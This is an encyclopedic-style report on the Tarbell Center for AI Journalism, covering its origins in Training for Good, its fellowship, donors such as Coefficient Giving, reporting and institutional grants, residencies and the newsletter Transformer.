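# The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism: how it trains, places and funds reporters who cover AI

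## What the Tarbell Center is and where it came from

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that pays for news reporting about artificial intelligence (AI). It owns one specialist publication, *Transformer*, but works mostly through other newsrooms. Its best-known program is the year-long Tarbell Fellowship. According to the center's *Fellowship* page in October 2026, fellows train in AI and journalism for three months, then spend nine months as reporters in a host newsroom, whose editors assign and edit their stories. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell also makes small reporting grants for particular pieces of work and larger institutional grants to news organisations or media ventures for a team, desk or series. Its residencies give experienced journalists paid time to study AI or report on it in depth.

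Most of the money comes from donors who fear that advanced AI could do damage on a very large scale. One of Tarbell's priorities is scrutiny of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. This raises the concern that donors could influence coverage of these companies. Tarbell addresses it with a firewall, a rule that donors have no say in what journalists report. When Tarbell announced its institutional grants, it promised to leave editorial decisions entirely to the newsrooms (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

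### The name

Ida Tarbell (1857–1944) was an American journalist who became known for her history of Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, which then refined most of the country's oil. *McClure's Magazine* published it in instalments from 1902 to 1904. She drew on court records, testimony to public inquiries and long interviews with a senior Standard Oil executive to show how the company had used secret rebates from the railroads to undercut its rivals. The US Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in 1911. The government had built its own case, but historians usually credit her series with turning the public against the company.

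The name suits an organisation that wants reporters to scrutinise a few powerful firms in a young industry. It also suits the funding model, since *McClure's* paid for years of research that a daily paper could not have afforded. A less comfortable parallel is that critics accused Tarbell of a grudge, though her documents held up regardless of her motives. Her father had been a small oil producer in the part of Pennsylvania that Standard Oil came to dominate.

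Tarbell, a planned news site about money in American politics, also took its name from Ida Tarbell but has no connection with the AI nonprofit. Nieman Lab (2017), which covered the plans, described her as an "early muckraker" (the period's word for reporters who dug up corruption).

### From Training for Good to a separate charity

Cillian Crosson, who founded the Tarbell Center and still runs it, came to journalism from another field. In 2021, he and two co-founders, Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson, started a charity called Training for Good through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities, with a seed grant of $175,000. Charity Entrepreneurship announced it as a way to fill skill gaps in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists, though by no means all, give priority to risks from advanced AI. The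 incubator's other new charities that year included one for the welfare of farmed shrimp and one for alcohol taxes.

Training for Good launched in September 2021 and spent a year testing programs, including courses in salary negotiation and grantmaking. It kept one of about seven, a fellowship that placed people in European think tanks working on technology policy. In a post in late 2022, Training for Good concluded that it should place early-career people directly into influential jobs that are hard to get. It added that doing this well did not seem to require expertise in those careers, only skill at finding candidates and arranging placements. It chose journalism next, so the Tarbell Fellowship began as a placement program run by people who were good at that work.

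On 2 September 2022 Crosson posted *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* on a forum for effective altruists. The program would start on 1 March 2023 and offer stipends of up to $50,000. The post listed global poverty and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) as examples of topics fellows might cover, and a later post by Training for Good added animal welfare. More than 950 people applied and seven got in.

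The second call for applicants, for a cohort starting in March 2024, dropped poverty and animals and narrowed the subject to emerging technologies, above all AI. The Tarbell Fellowship now argued that people who wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI were neglecting journalism as a career, and that reporters could lead public debate, draw attention to policy proposals and hold the big AI laboratories to account. Three of the first seven fellows were at TIME, one was at Coda and another was freelancing with the *New Yorker*. Charity Entrepreneurship's *TRAINING FOR GOOD*, a progress page from 2023, was blunter about the purpose, predicting that the journalists would "encourage the adoption of effective regulation". Tarbell now describes its aims more neutrally, and on Idealist's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page it promises to choose whom to fund on merit and understanding, "not ideological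 alignment".

Accounts of the launch differ by a year because Crosson announced the fellowship and collected applications in 2022, but the first fellows started in 2023. Tarbell now uses 2022 as its founding date, while its second call for applicants gives 2023 as the launch year. Some of Tarbell's statements blur the two. In a mid-2024 hiring notice, for example, Tarbell wrote that it had placed journalists at TIME and elsewhere "since 2022", though its first cohort could not have started work until some months later.

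The two fellowships then outgrew the charity that had started them. Conrad wrote in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that Training for Good had split into Talos Network, which kept the European policy fellowship, and Tarbell, and that each had a budget of more than $1.5 million in 2024. Crosson ran both for a time. When Conrad wrote the appeal, Crosson was still interim executive director of Talos, which was looking for a new chief executive so that he could leave to run Tarbell.

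Tarbell took longer to become a separate legal entity. After the split it operated under fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an existing charity receives donations for a project and shares its tax status with it. The sponsor was the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland. According to *Tarbell*, the project's profile on the donation site Every.org, the trading name on the paperwork was still "Training for Good", although Talos was describing itself as the former Training for Good. The sponsorship was still running after mid-2024. A later profile on the same site, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, which carries an appeal from 2025, lists the present legal entity as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc. It is an independent public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donations to it are tax-deductible.

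Tarbell's largest donor by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its support dates from when Training for Good ran the fellowship. It recommended a $575,000 grant to Training for Good for the fellowship and general costs, and classed the grant as part of its work on global catastrophic risks.

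### The case for paying for AI journalism

In a September 2025 fundraising appeal on Manifund, a site where donors pick projects to support, the Tarbell Center gave its fullest explanation of why people who worry about AI should fund reporters when they could fund engineers or lobbyists.

The argument starts with a forecast that advanced AI could arrive within 5 to 20 years and might bring AI-enabled bioterrorism, mass unemployment, or systems that escape their makers' control. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and in its profile *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* the organisation concedes that the companies' talk of human-level AI "may simply be marketing hype". But the argument does not depend entirely on the forecast, because the profile also lists harms that have already occurred, such as deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and AI-assisted scams.

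Tarbell first argues that reporting can help hold AI companies to their voluntary commitments. Frontier AI companies have published safety policies in which they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to take precautions if they find any. Where no law compels a company to keep such a promise, a journalist can still embarrass it by reporting that it broke one. This is plausible, and much business reporting has always worked this way. But Tarbell cites no example in the appeal of a story that made an AI company go back to keeping its promises.

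Tarbell has stronger evidence for its claim about lobbying. It cites California's SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models but was vetoed by the governor in 2024. It also cites Leading the Future, a pro-AI super-PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend without limit). Companies do lobby over AI law, and reporters know how to follow political money. Tarbell's grants have also produced stories of this general kind. One funded an investigation of the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and POLITICO published. The appeal gives examples of coverage but no evidence that such stories change what legislators do.

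Tarbell also argues that reporters who know the field will recognise "warning shots", incidents that do limited harm but give early evidence of a larger danger, and will report them with suitable urgency, where a generalist might miss them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave some support to the idea that Tarbell's reporters know the field. He commented under the appeal that those who had contacted him had read the papers they asked about and made fewer factual errors than he was used to. He was not a neutral witness, since he was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time. Besides reading carefully, reporters also have to judge which incidents point to something worse, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that.

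The last service is informing decision-makers, who Tarbell says include policymakers and the companies' own employees. Its case for this service is mostly assertion. The closest the appeal comes to evidence is that the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and other outlets have cited *Transformer*, which shows that journalists read it.

Tarbell thinks donations are needed because newsrooms will not supply this reporting themselves, mainly for lack of money. Most outlets have no dependable revenue, so they drop expensive investigations first, and their remaining editors concentrate on the day's news. Even attentive technology desks tend to put model releases and funding deals ahead of slower-moving subjects, such as technical research or policy in China. In the earlier *Tarbell* profile, the organisation estimated that only "a few dozen" reporters covered AI full time, but it did not explain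 how it reached that number.

Few people in journalism would deny that newsrooms are short of money, but that doesn't mean they are short of AI coverage, since an editor with a shrinking budget can still move reporters onto a popular subject. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, raised roughly this doubt in a November 2025 review that appears in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry. He was unsure that the area needed more investment, since the amount of technology reporting grew daily and he never had trouble finding material. But he called Tarbell "pretty unique" and said he would be fine with it getting a good deal more money. Tarbell could reply that the shortage is of slow, expensive stories, and that the volume of product news can hide it. That seems likely, given how newsrooms spend, but the appeal doesn't include the evidence needed to establish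 it, which would be a count of AI stories by type and some idea of which ones editors would have paid for anyway.

Tarbell's second explanation for the shortfall is that many journalists doubt AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it, because few have looked closely at the evidence. Training might address this problem, but newsroom grants do not. Tarbell's critics have focused on this point, where supporting journalism comes closest to changing journalists' minds.

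Tarbell's ambitions have grown quickly. In the earlier profile, the target was 1,000 high-quality AI stories at major outlets by 2029. In the September 2025 appeal, it was 10,000 by 2030, and Tarbell hoped that every major newsroom would eventually have a team that deeply understood AI's large-scale risks.

### Leadership, staff and budget

The senior staff come partly from effective altruism and AI safety and partly from newsrooms. Crosson is executive director and president. Sawyer Bernath, the operations director and treasurer, used to run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academic researchers. Leah Harrison, whom the 2025 appeal lists as partnerships director, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg. Shakeel Hashim edits *Transformer* and sits on Tarbell's leadership team. According to *Transformer*, he has worked as a journalist and editor at the *Economist* and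 as head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism.

In mid-2024 Tarbell was advertising for what it called its "first few hires". By October 2026 it had 12 people, according to a Manifund count based on Tarbell's team page. Tech Jobs for Good's page *The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism Jobs* still puts the number below ten, and places the organisation in London and San Francisco.

Conrad put Tarbell's 2024 budget at more than $1.5 million. In September 2025, the Tarbell Center appealed for another $6.4 million to expand its programs in 2026, and it planned to test institutional grants that year with $500,000. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the center pledged in October 2026 to spend $10 million by the end of 2027.

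## How the fellowship trains reporters and places them in newsrooms

The Tarbell Fellowship is the center's oldest program. Someone who applied in autumn 2026 will start work in a newsroom in September 2027 and finish in May 2028.

### Selection

For the 2027-28 cohort, the Tarbell Center took applications from 28 September to 22 November 2026. It invited subject-matter experts as well as journalists, so a machine-learning researcher with little newsroom experience could apply. In the previous cycle, the form took about an hour, according to *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*, a listing on the media jobs board Mediabistro. Applicants sent a CV, a few short answers and one to three writing samples.

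Applicants who pass that stage take a work test in December or January. Last time this was a timed writing task of two to four hours. Tarbell then holds its own interviews in January and February, newsrooms hold theirs in February and March, and selection ends in late March. In the previous cycle, Tarbell had scheduled both sets of interviews for March. By interviewing first, Tarbell decides which candidates the newsrooms meet. A newsroom can presumably still turn a candidate down, since it holds its own interviews.

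Fewer than one in 130 applicants got into the fellowship's first cohort. In mid-2024, when Tarbell was hiring someone to run the program, it described a pool of more than 1,000 fellowship candidates. The job included grading writing samples without knowing who wrote them. This prevents a well-known employer or a mutual friend from helping an applicant at that stage, though either could still help at the interviews.

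Tarbell has changed how it describes its ideal applicant. For the 2024 cohort, it asked for a deep understanding of AI and the potential to become an exceptional journalist, and it put potential ahead of experience. A year later, in a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, it wrote that its ideal applicants were "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". For 2026, it asked instead for people who were thinking deeply about the implications of transformative AI.

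The 2025 wording favoured people who were already worried, while the 2026 wording would suit a well-informed sceptic equally well. Tarbell has also asked applicants to want the truth of a story even when it conflicts with their earlier beliefs. This condition appears in its 2024 call and in *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*, a listing for the 2026 cohort on the British careers site Journo Resources. None of this wording shows how the graders and interviewers weigh an applicant's views in practice.

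Tarbell now advertises well beyond the effective altruism community. Notices for the 2026 cohort ran on Opportunities for Africans, a site that collects scholarships and fellowships, and on the jobs board of the National Association of Black Journalists (NABJ, *Tarbell Fellow*, 2025). But Tarbell now aims the program mainly at people who already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong, where its partner newsrooms are. It warns that visa sponsorship is uncommon and needs the newsroom's approval.

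### The course and the summit

The 2027 course lasts nine weeks, from 7 June to 6 August, though Tarbell calls the training a three-month program. Fellows take the course remotely and full time, with guest lectures and graded assignments. A week-long summit is provisionally set for 16 to 20 August.

The first courses took much less time. Fellows in the 2024 cohort were to study about ten hours a week for eight weeks, roughly a quarter of the hours in nine weeks of full-time study. The early course covered the technical basics of AI and AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and institutions that might control the technology. By mid-2024 Tarbell was calling it AI Journalism Fundamentals, and the new manager was to run sessions on reporting skills as well as on AI. Adding reporting skills makes sense because the program admits people who know AI better than they know reporting.

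Tarbell has said less about the syllabus than about the timetable. Speakers have included Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, and other AI reporters. Fellows also do some of the teaching. According to Journo Resources, senior fellows in the 2026 cohort had to spend about five extra hours a week on mentoring and workshops during the course.

The summit began as two weeks in Oxford, with some events in London. For the 2025 cohort, it shrank to a week and moved to San Francisco, much closer to the companies fellows would cover. It consists of talks, workshops and networking events, and Tarbell pays for travel and accommodation.

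### Who pays and who edits

Fellows start work in September under the host newsroom's editors, and Tarbell funds the placement. The newsroom gets a trained AI reporter while paying little or nothing in wages. An NBC News story and the end of a placement at Semafor later became part of a dispute over whether reporting stays independent under such an arrangement.

The fellow's legal employer may differ between placements. Tarbell told applicants for 2024 that the details would vary by outlet. Its mid-2024 advertisement for an operations manager listed coordinating with placement organisations on outgoing grants as a duty. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least some newsrooms received money from Tarbell and paid the fellow themselves. Practice may have changed since.

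The advertised pay for earlier cohorts probably covered nine months, not a full year. Tarbell offered the 2024 stipend "for the duration of their placement", and its 2025 call tied the money to the nine months from September to May. For 2026, Journo Resources used the same phrase about the placement, but its salary line reads "pa" (per year), and NABJ also quoted the range as a yearly figure. Job boards usually have a standard box for salary, so the fuller description is probably more reliable.

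The terms for 2027-28 are less clear. Tarbell now offers "salaries" of $75,000 to $120,000, a word that normally implies a yearly rate, but gives no period beside the figures. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open*, calls the same sums stipends. If $75,000 covers only the nine-month placement, the fellow earns the equivalent of $100,000 a year. If it covers all twelve months, including the training, the yearly rate is $75,000.

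Whether fellows are paid before their placement starts matters more now than it did in 2024, when the course took ten hours a week and a fellow could have kept another job. Tarbell now requires full-time attendance and doesn't allow fellows to combine the fellowship with a degree or other training. If pay started only with the placement, fellows would need savings to get through the summer, which would favour applicants who have them.

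Some fellows stay longer than nine months. In its 2025 call, Tarbell wrote that it was open to funding extensions up to 24 months if there was mutual interest. In its Manifund appeal that September, it said it was paying for 12-month extensions that some alumni had accepted at their host newsrooms. With an extension, a fellow spends 21 months in a newsroom at Tarbell's expense. The 2027-28 terms mention a possible additional year but don't promise to fund it.

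An extension keeps a specialist on the beat and gives the reporter nearly two years of work to show, which makes them more likely to be hired. The extension also lets a newsroom put off deciding whether the reporter is worth paying from its own budget.

### How the program has grown

| Cohort | Advertised pay | Training | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | up to $50,000 | – | 7 |
| 2024 | $35,000–$50,000 | 8-week course, part time; 2-week summit | at least 6 placements |
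| 2025 | up to $50,000 | 10-week course; 1-week summit | 16 |
| 2026-27 | $60,000–$80,000; senior fellows $90,000–$110,000 | 10-week course, full time; 1-week summit | 20 planned |
| 2027-28 | $75,000–$120,000; senior fellows $115,000–$135,000 | 9-week course, full time; 1-week summit | selection due March 2027 |

The figure for 2024 comes from the six newsrooms where Tarbell reported placing fellows that year. The 16 and the 20 come from the September 2025 appeal, in which Tarbell proposed that increase, with five of the 20 as senior fellows. By then it had also raised the maximum stipend it quoted to $70,000, from $50,000 in its original call for 2025.

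The top of the pay range for ordinary fellows has more than doubled since 2025, partly because Tarbell is now looking for more experienced journalists as well. It described the early fellowship as a program for early-career journalists and the 2026 one as open to mid-career journalists too. Ordinary fellows' pay depended only on location in 2026, but for 2027-28 it also depends on years of professional experience. Senior fellows now need at least seven years of experience, up from five, and Tarbell reserves the title for those with the strongest records.

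The host newsrooms have also changed. In 2024 they were TIME, MIT Technology Review, Ars Technica, the technology site The Information, the European policy site Euractiv and Lawfare, which covers national security law. The 12 hosts that Tarbell advertised for 2025 included the Los Angeles Times, The Verge and the South China Morning Post, as well as much smaller outlets such as the newsletters ChinaTalk and Understanding AI.

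Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and NBC News joined Tarbell's partner newsrooms during 2025. By October 2026 the partners included NPR, *USA Today*, CNBC, *Fortune*, TechCrunch and *Scientific American*. A fellow can be a large part of a newsletter's staff but adds little to the size of Bloomberg's.

The fellowship has grown unevenly around the world. As of September 2026, its partner newsrooms were in seven cities: Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington. None were in Brussels, where Euractiv is based and the European Union makes its AI law. Tarbell cautioned that the list might change.

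In its 2025 appeal, Tarbell named six fellows as examples of its placements. Aisha Down went to the *Guardian*, Harry Booth to TIME, Rocket Drew to The Information, Vincent Chow to the *South China Morning Post*, Nilesh Christopher to the *Los Angeles Times* and Jakub Kraus to Lawfare. These are real reporting jobs at established outlets, and together they cover the industry's home state of California, its main foreign rival, China, and the law. However, a placement that Tarbell pays for is weaker evidence of success than a job the newsroom pays for afterwards.

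### What became of the fellows

By September 2025 Tarbell counted 25 fellowship placements, but its other numbers add up to at least 29: seven fellows in 2023, at least six placements in 2024 and 16 fellows in 2025. Some of the 2023 fellows may not have had the usual kind of placement (one was freelancing), or 16 may have been the number of places available in 2025 rather than the number filled.

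Tarbell reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Some of the rest were still reporting, either as freelancers or on extensions that Tarbell funded, while others had left for what it called "impactful roles" outside journalism. Tarbell was right to leave the extensions out of the 42%, because they are weak evidence that a newsroom would pay for the reporter itself. But it did not define a leading outlet, and the figure excludes anyone who did the fellowship part time.

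The percentage must also be based on very few people. The 2025 cohort was only beginning its placements that September, so nearly all the alumni would have come from the first two cohorts, which probably had between 10 and 20 members in total. A rate of 42% could mean five people out of 12, the smallest group that gives that figure. In a group that size, one more job would have raised the success rate to 50%.

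The main problem with the 42% figure is that there is nothing to compare it with, and a larger group would not solve that. Tarbell picks a handful of fellows from about a thousand applicants, using a writing test and interviews designed to find people who will do well in newsrooms. Many of them might have found good jobs without the fellowship. A natural comparison group would be candidates who reached the newsroom interviews but narrowly missed out. If far fewer of those candidates were reporting for leading outlets two years later, Tarbell could reasonably credit the fellowship with much of the difference.

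Such a comparison will matter more as the fellowship takes on more experienced people. A reporter who has worked for seven years is more likely than a beginner to be in a good job two years later, with or without Tarbell. The share of alumni in such jobs could therefore rise sharply even if the training and placement added nothing.

Career figures don't measure how well fellows do the work. The most detailed outside opinion on that is Marius Hobbhahn's comment under the Manifund appeal. Besides praising the fellows' preparation and accuracy, he wrote that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions and wrote better articles. He added that "better" did not mean they represented his opinion, and that they often pressed him on the limitations of the work.

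Hobbhahn's opinion on accuracy deserves some weight, because a researcher is well placed to spot mistakes in an article about his own research. His last point is the most reassuring, since a reporter who shared a source's outlook might go easy on him. But he was judging only the stories that involved him, from memory, and Apollo Research is the kind of AI safety organisation that Tarbell's donors tend to favour. He made his $10,000 recommendation as a regrantor, someone who chooses which projects to fund on Manifund. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, had heard separately from a couple of people who admired Tarbell's reporters, but he also cited Hobbhahn's recommendation as a good sign when he explained his own donation.

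Hobbhahn's claim about errors would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take articles by fellows and by other reporters at the same newsrooms, remove the bylines, and ask the scientists whose work the articles describe to mark the mistakes.

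## Who pays for Tarbell and how it gives money to journalism

Tarbell depends on donations, and most of the money has come from Coefficient Giving. Manifund keeps a public database of AI safety grants called Trace, and by autumn 2026 its entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* listed 17 donations since 2022, worth $25,993,457. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of this, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and now funds work on AI risk, gave another 8%.

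### The donors

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Coefficient Giving, to Training for Good | $999,000 |
| 2023 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $816,000 |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $150,000 |
| 2024–25 | Jaan Tallinn, two donations | $1,303,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2,888,000 |
| probably 2025–26 | Coefficient Giving, two donations | about $18.4 million |
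| September 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $807,000 |

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, first published the earliest of these grants at $575,000. It changed the amount in February 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* gives the new figure as $999,000. Part of the money was for Training for Good's general costs, so the fellowship received less than the full sum.

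Subtracting the three Coefficient grants of known size from the donor's total leaves $18.4 million for the other two. Both are probably recent, since Tarbell's plans for institutional grants grew from $500,000 to at least $10 million between September 2025 and October 2026. All the other donations in Trace add up to about $7.6 million over four years, and Tarbell also had to pay fellows and staff from that money. The two large grants almost certainly made the bigger plan possible.

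Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly funds projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival. His latest donation was for general support, so Tarbell can spend it on any of its programs. The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that build the effective altruism movement, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In Trace, Manifund lists Tallinn's latest donation under "Training pipelines" and several small donations from individuals under "Advocacy".

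Trace doesn't list every donor. The entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* in a directory of civic technology projects names several others without giving amounts, including the Casey & Family Foundation, the Newman Family Charitable Fund, the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Tarbell's income is therefore somewhat higher than $26.0 million, and Coefficient's share is somewhat lower than 89%. But even another $1 million from the missing donors would lower Coefficient's share only to about 86%.

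Tarbell has tried to find more donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match up to $200,000 of public donations in autumn 2025, dollar for dollar. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, objected in his review in Trace both to matching campaigns and to "trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone but Open Philanthropy. He called both a sort of tragedy of the commons, in which each party acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off.

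He didn't spell out the argument, but presumably it runs as follows. Few people outside the big foundations give to AI causes, so if Tarbell wins one of them over, another charity may lose a donor, and Tarbell could perhaps have got the money from Open Philanthropy anyway. This is a reasonable objection to most charities' fundraising. It is weaker for an organisation that pays for news, because relying on a single donor with strong views on AI would make readers more suspicious of it than of, say, a laboratory.

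The campaign hardly changed the balance. Tarbell's Manifund page, which was secondary to its main public appeal, raised $28,650 towards a target of $6.4 million.

### Why Tarbell sent money back

On 24 September 2026 the Tarbell Center announced that it had returned that $28,650 to Manifund and would stop taking donations through the site and advertising its own funding opportunities there. It said it did this because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison.

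Ellison ran Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, and pleaded guilty to fraud after it and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Tarbell did not elaborate on its decision, but it funds investigative reporting and grew out of effective altruism, so it has an obvious interest in keeping its distance from the scandal.

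Marius Hobbhahn and Ryan Kidd had given $10,000 each, Abramovitch $7,500 and three other people a total of $1,150. These donations add up to exactly $28,650, so Trace's total still includes donations that Tarbell has sent back.

Tarbell stated no complaint about any of the six. It objected to the organisation that passed their money on, which is a stricter standard than many charities apply. However, the refund cost it only about 0.1% of its recorded income. Giving up a grant from Coefficient would be a far harder test, and nothing comparable has happened. Tarbell's other published limit, stated on its donation page, is that it refuses anonymous donations above $10,000. Neither policy would exclude a rich donor who gave openly and had firm opinions about AI.

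### Reporting grants

Tarbell's reporting grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 in 2026. The maximum was $15,000 in the round that opened in August 2025 (Roush, 2025).

Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can apply for Tarbell's grants. The money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). This matters most to freelancers, because a publication's fee may fall far short of paying for months of investigation.

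Tarbell mainly funds written journalism but will consider other formats, according to its notice in CASW's *Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism*. It wants the stories it funds to appear in established outlets, which gives an outside editor the chance to reject a weak story but makes the grants less useful to reporters who publish independently.

Applicants for reporting grants don't need a background in AI. Tarbell called one desirable for the round that closed in March 2026 and particularly encouraged investigative journalists to apply, according to I-79 Media's *AI Reporting Grants at Tarbell Centre*. Unlike the fellowship, the grants don't include a course, so it makes sense to give them to people who already know how to investigate.

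Both rounds in 2026 had the same six focus areas:

- accountability reporting on frontier AI companies
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in government and the military
- AI's effects on labour
- developments in China

The August 2025 list covered many of the same topics but had no separate entry for labour or China. It included analysis of how AI might reshape society "(or not)", which allowed for a sceptical answer.

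The grants have paid for stories both within and well outside the usual concerns of AI safety. One supported "Power Hungry", *MIT Technology Review*'s work on AI and energy. Critics of the industry raise its electricity use as a problem whether or not they think advanced AI could become dangerous. Another grant paid for an article in *Le Monde*, published around the time of the 2025 Paris AI summit, on how to evaluate the safety of AI models, which is much closer to what Tarbell's donors worry about.

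It is harder to establish how much Tarbell has given away. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, put its giving over the previous four years at about $400,000, largely through early-career programs and individual reporting projects. But in its September 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center used the same figure for its reporting grants in a single year, and it wanted to double the amount to $800,000 in 2026. (Elsewhere in the appeal it gave its plan for 2025 as $350,000.)

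The four-year figure can't include the fellowship. Stipends for 16 fellows would have cost $560,000 in 2025 alone, even at $35,000 each, the lowest amount advertised for the 2024 cohort.

The $400,000 figure is more likely to be one year's budget mistaken for a four-year total than a total for reporting grants. The article is an AI-drafted summary of Semafor's report that a human editor revised, so such a mistake would not be surprising. A total for reporting grants is conceivable, because Tarbell had funded more than 25 projects by September 2025, and 25 projects at the old maximum of $15,000 would have cost $375,000. But Tarbell then held two more rounds with a higher maximum, so if the total was still only $400,000 in October 2026, it had fallen far short of its plans for both years.

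### Institutional grants

In October 2026, Tarbell announced a $10 million program that moved it from paying for stories to paying for whole teams. Abu-Fadel reported that Tarbell expects to give between $50,000 and $500,000 at a time and may give selected projects several million dollars.

Crosson argued that strong coverage needs resources inside newsrooms and that the fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. A wider range is plausible because outlets with grants can choose reporters whom Tarbell might not have picked as fellows, but it will depend on which outlets win the grants.

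The priorities that Roush reported and those for reporting grants both include frontier companies, China and labour. The differences follow the case Tarbell made to donors in 2025. Tarbell now asks specifically for investigations of lobbying and campaign finance and for reporting on AI incidents, the subject of its argument about warning shots. It also lists AI's "transformative potential". AI in government and the military is a focus area for reporting grants but not a separate priority in the list Roush reported.

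The first two awards involve NPR, the American public radio network. *Machine Gods*, a video podcast made with NPR, received $480,000. Its presenters, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, used to host the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. They planned to release two free episodes a week from October 2026. Roose had already spoken to Tarbell's fellows, and Newton had worked with Tarbell through his publication, Platformer.

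The other $250,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence team. Tani reported that it would help the team expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics, money and power.

This smaller grant fits better with Tarbell's argument that newsrooms neglect slow, expensive work. A desk that covers money and power is well suited to tracing a company's political spending. A twice-weekly show like *Machine Gods* will probably spend much of its time on recent events, and its hosts had already made a podcast about technology without Tarbell's help. The better argument for funding the show is that two well-known presenters could reach many people who would never read a long investigation, though that depends on an audience the show had yet to build when it won the grant.

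The award also fits poorly with one of the arguments that sympathetic reviewers have made for Tarbell. In November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that AI reporting needed more investment and wondered whether people trying to do this work "even need fellowships". In his review, which Manifund reproduces in Trace, he was won over partly because the sums were modest, writing that a small amount of money per person could help people get on their feet and do something useful. Roose and Newton were already established, and $480,000 is not a small amount for a show with two hosts. Mowshowitz wrote almost a year before the award, so he may well see other merits in it.

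For the same money, Tarbell could have made 24 reporting grants at the 2026 maximum, or paid between four and six ordinary fellows at its current rates. A popular show might reach more people than 24 articles, so this comparison can't settle whether the podcast was a good choice. But it gives some support to a concern Abramovitch raised in October 2025, after speaking to Crosson for about an hour and a half. He thought Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been "that cost effective" in doing so. He admitted he hadn't done many calculations to support this, and he donated anyway.

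Tarbell has since chosen to grow even faster. *Machine Gods* alone received almost as much as the original pilot budget for institutional grants. The two NPR awards used about 7% of the $10 million. To distribute the rest by the end of 2027, Tarbell will have to make at least 19 more grants of $500,000, or about 185 of $50,000, unless it makes a few of the multimillion-dollar awards it has mentioned. Its staff of 12 would have to judge all the applications as well as run the other programs. A few very large grants would be easier to manage, but the result would then depend heavily on a few choices. Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026.

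### Residencies and *Transformer*

Tarbell's residencies give experienced journalists more freedom than its other programs do. On an early donation page, Tarbell offered senior writers money to pursue longer investigations, explore entrepreneurial projects and learn about AI. A resident doesn't have to fill a reporting job in a host newsroom, as a fellow does, or propose a particular story.

By September 2025 there had been three residents. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at the *New York Times*, spent six months in 2024 researching AI and considering future projects, then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Shakeel Hashim, also a 2024 resident, turned the position into a permanent job at Tarbell running *Transformer*. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at *Rest of World*, a site that covers technology outside the West, became a resident in 2025 and worked on subjects including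 AI in China.

Popper's residency was mainly for study, so it is hard to judge by counting articles. Any benefit would show up later in the stories he edits. Tarbell planned to support eight senior journalists a year by 2027, for six to 12 months each. The program still had its own page on Tarbell's website in October 2026.

Hashim's residency has had the most visible result, the relaunch of *Transformer* in September 2025 with a larger staff. Jasper Jackson, a former technology editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, became managing editor. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, joined as a reporter, and Jamie Condliffe, a former editor at the *New York Times*'s DealBook, took charge of opinion articles. In *Welcome to Transformer 2.0*, Hashim told subscribers they would get a weekly briefing and usually one or two other stories by email.

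*Transformer* covers "the power and politics of transformative AI". Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and that such technology could pose risks to society as a whole. Its staff don't claim to know how likely this is. Coefficient Giving provides most of the money, and *Transformer* takes no advertising or sponsorship.

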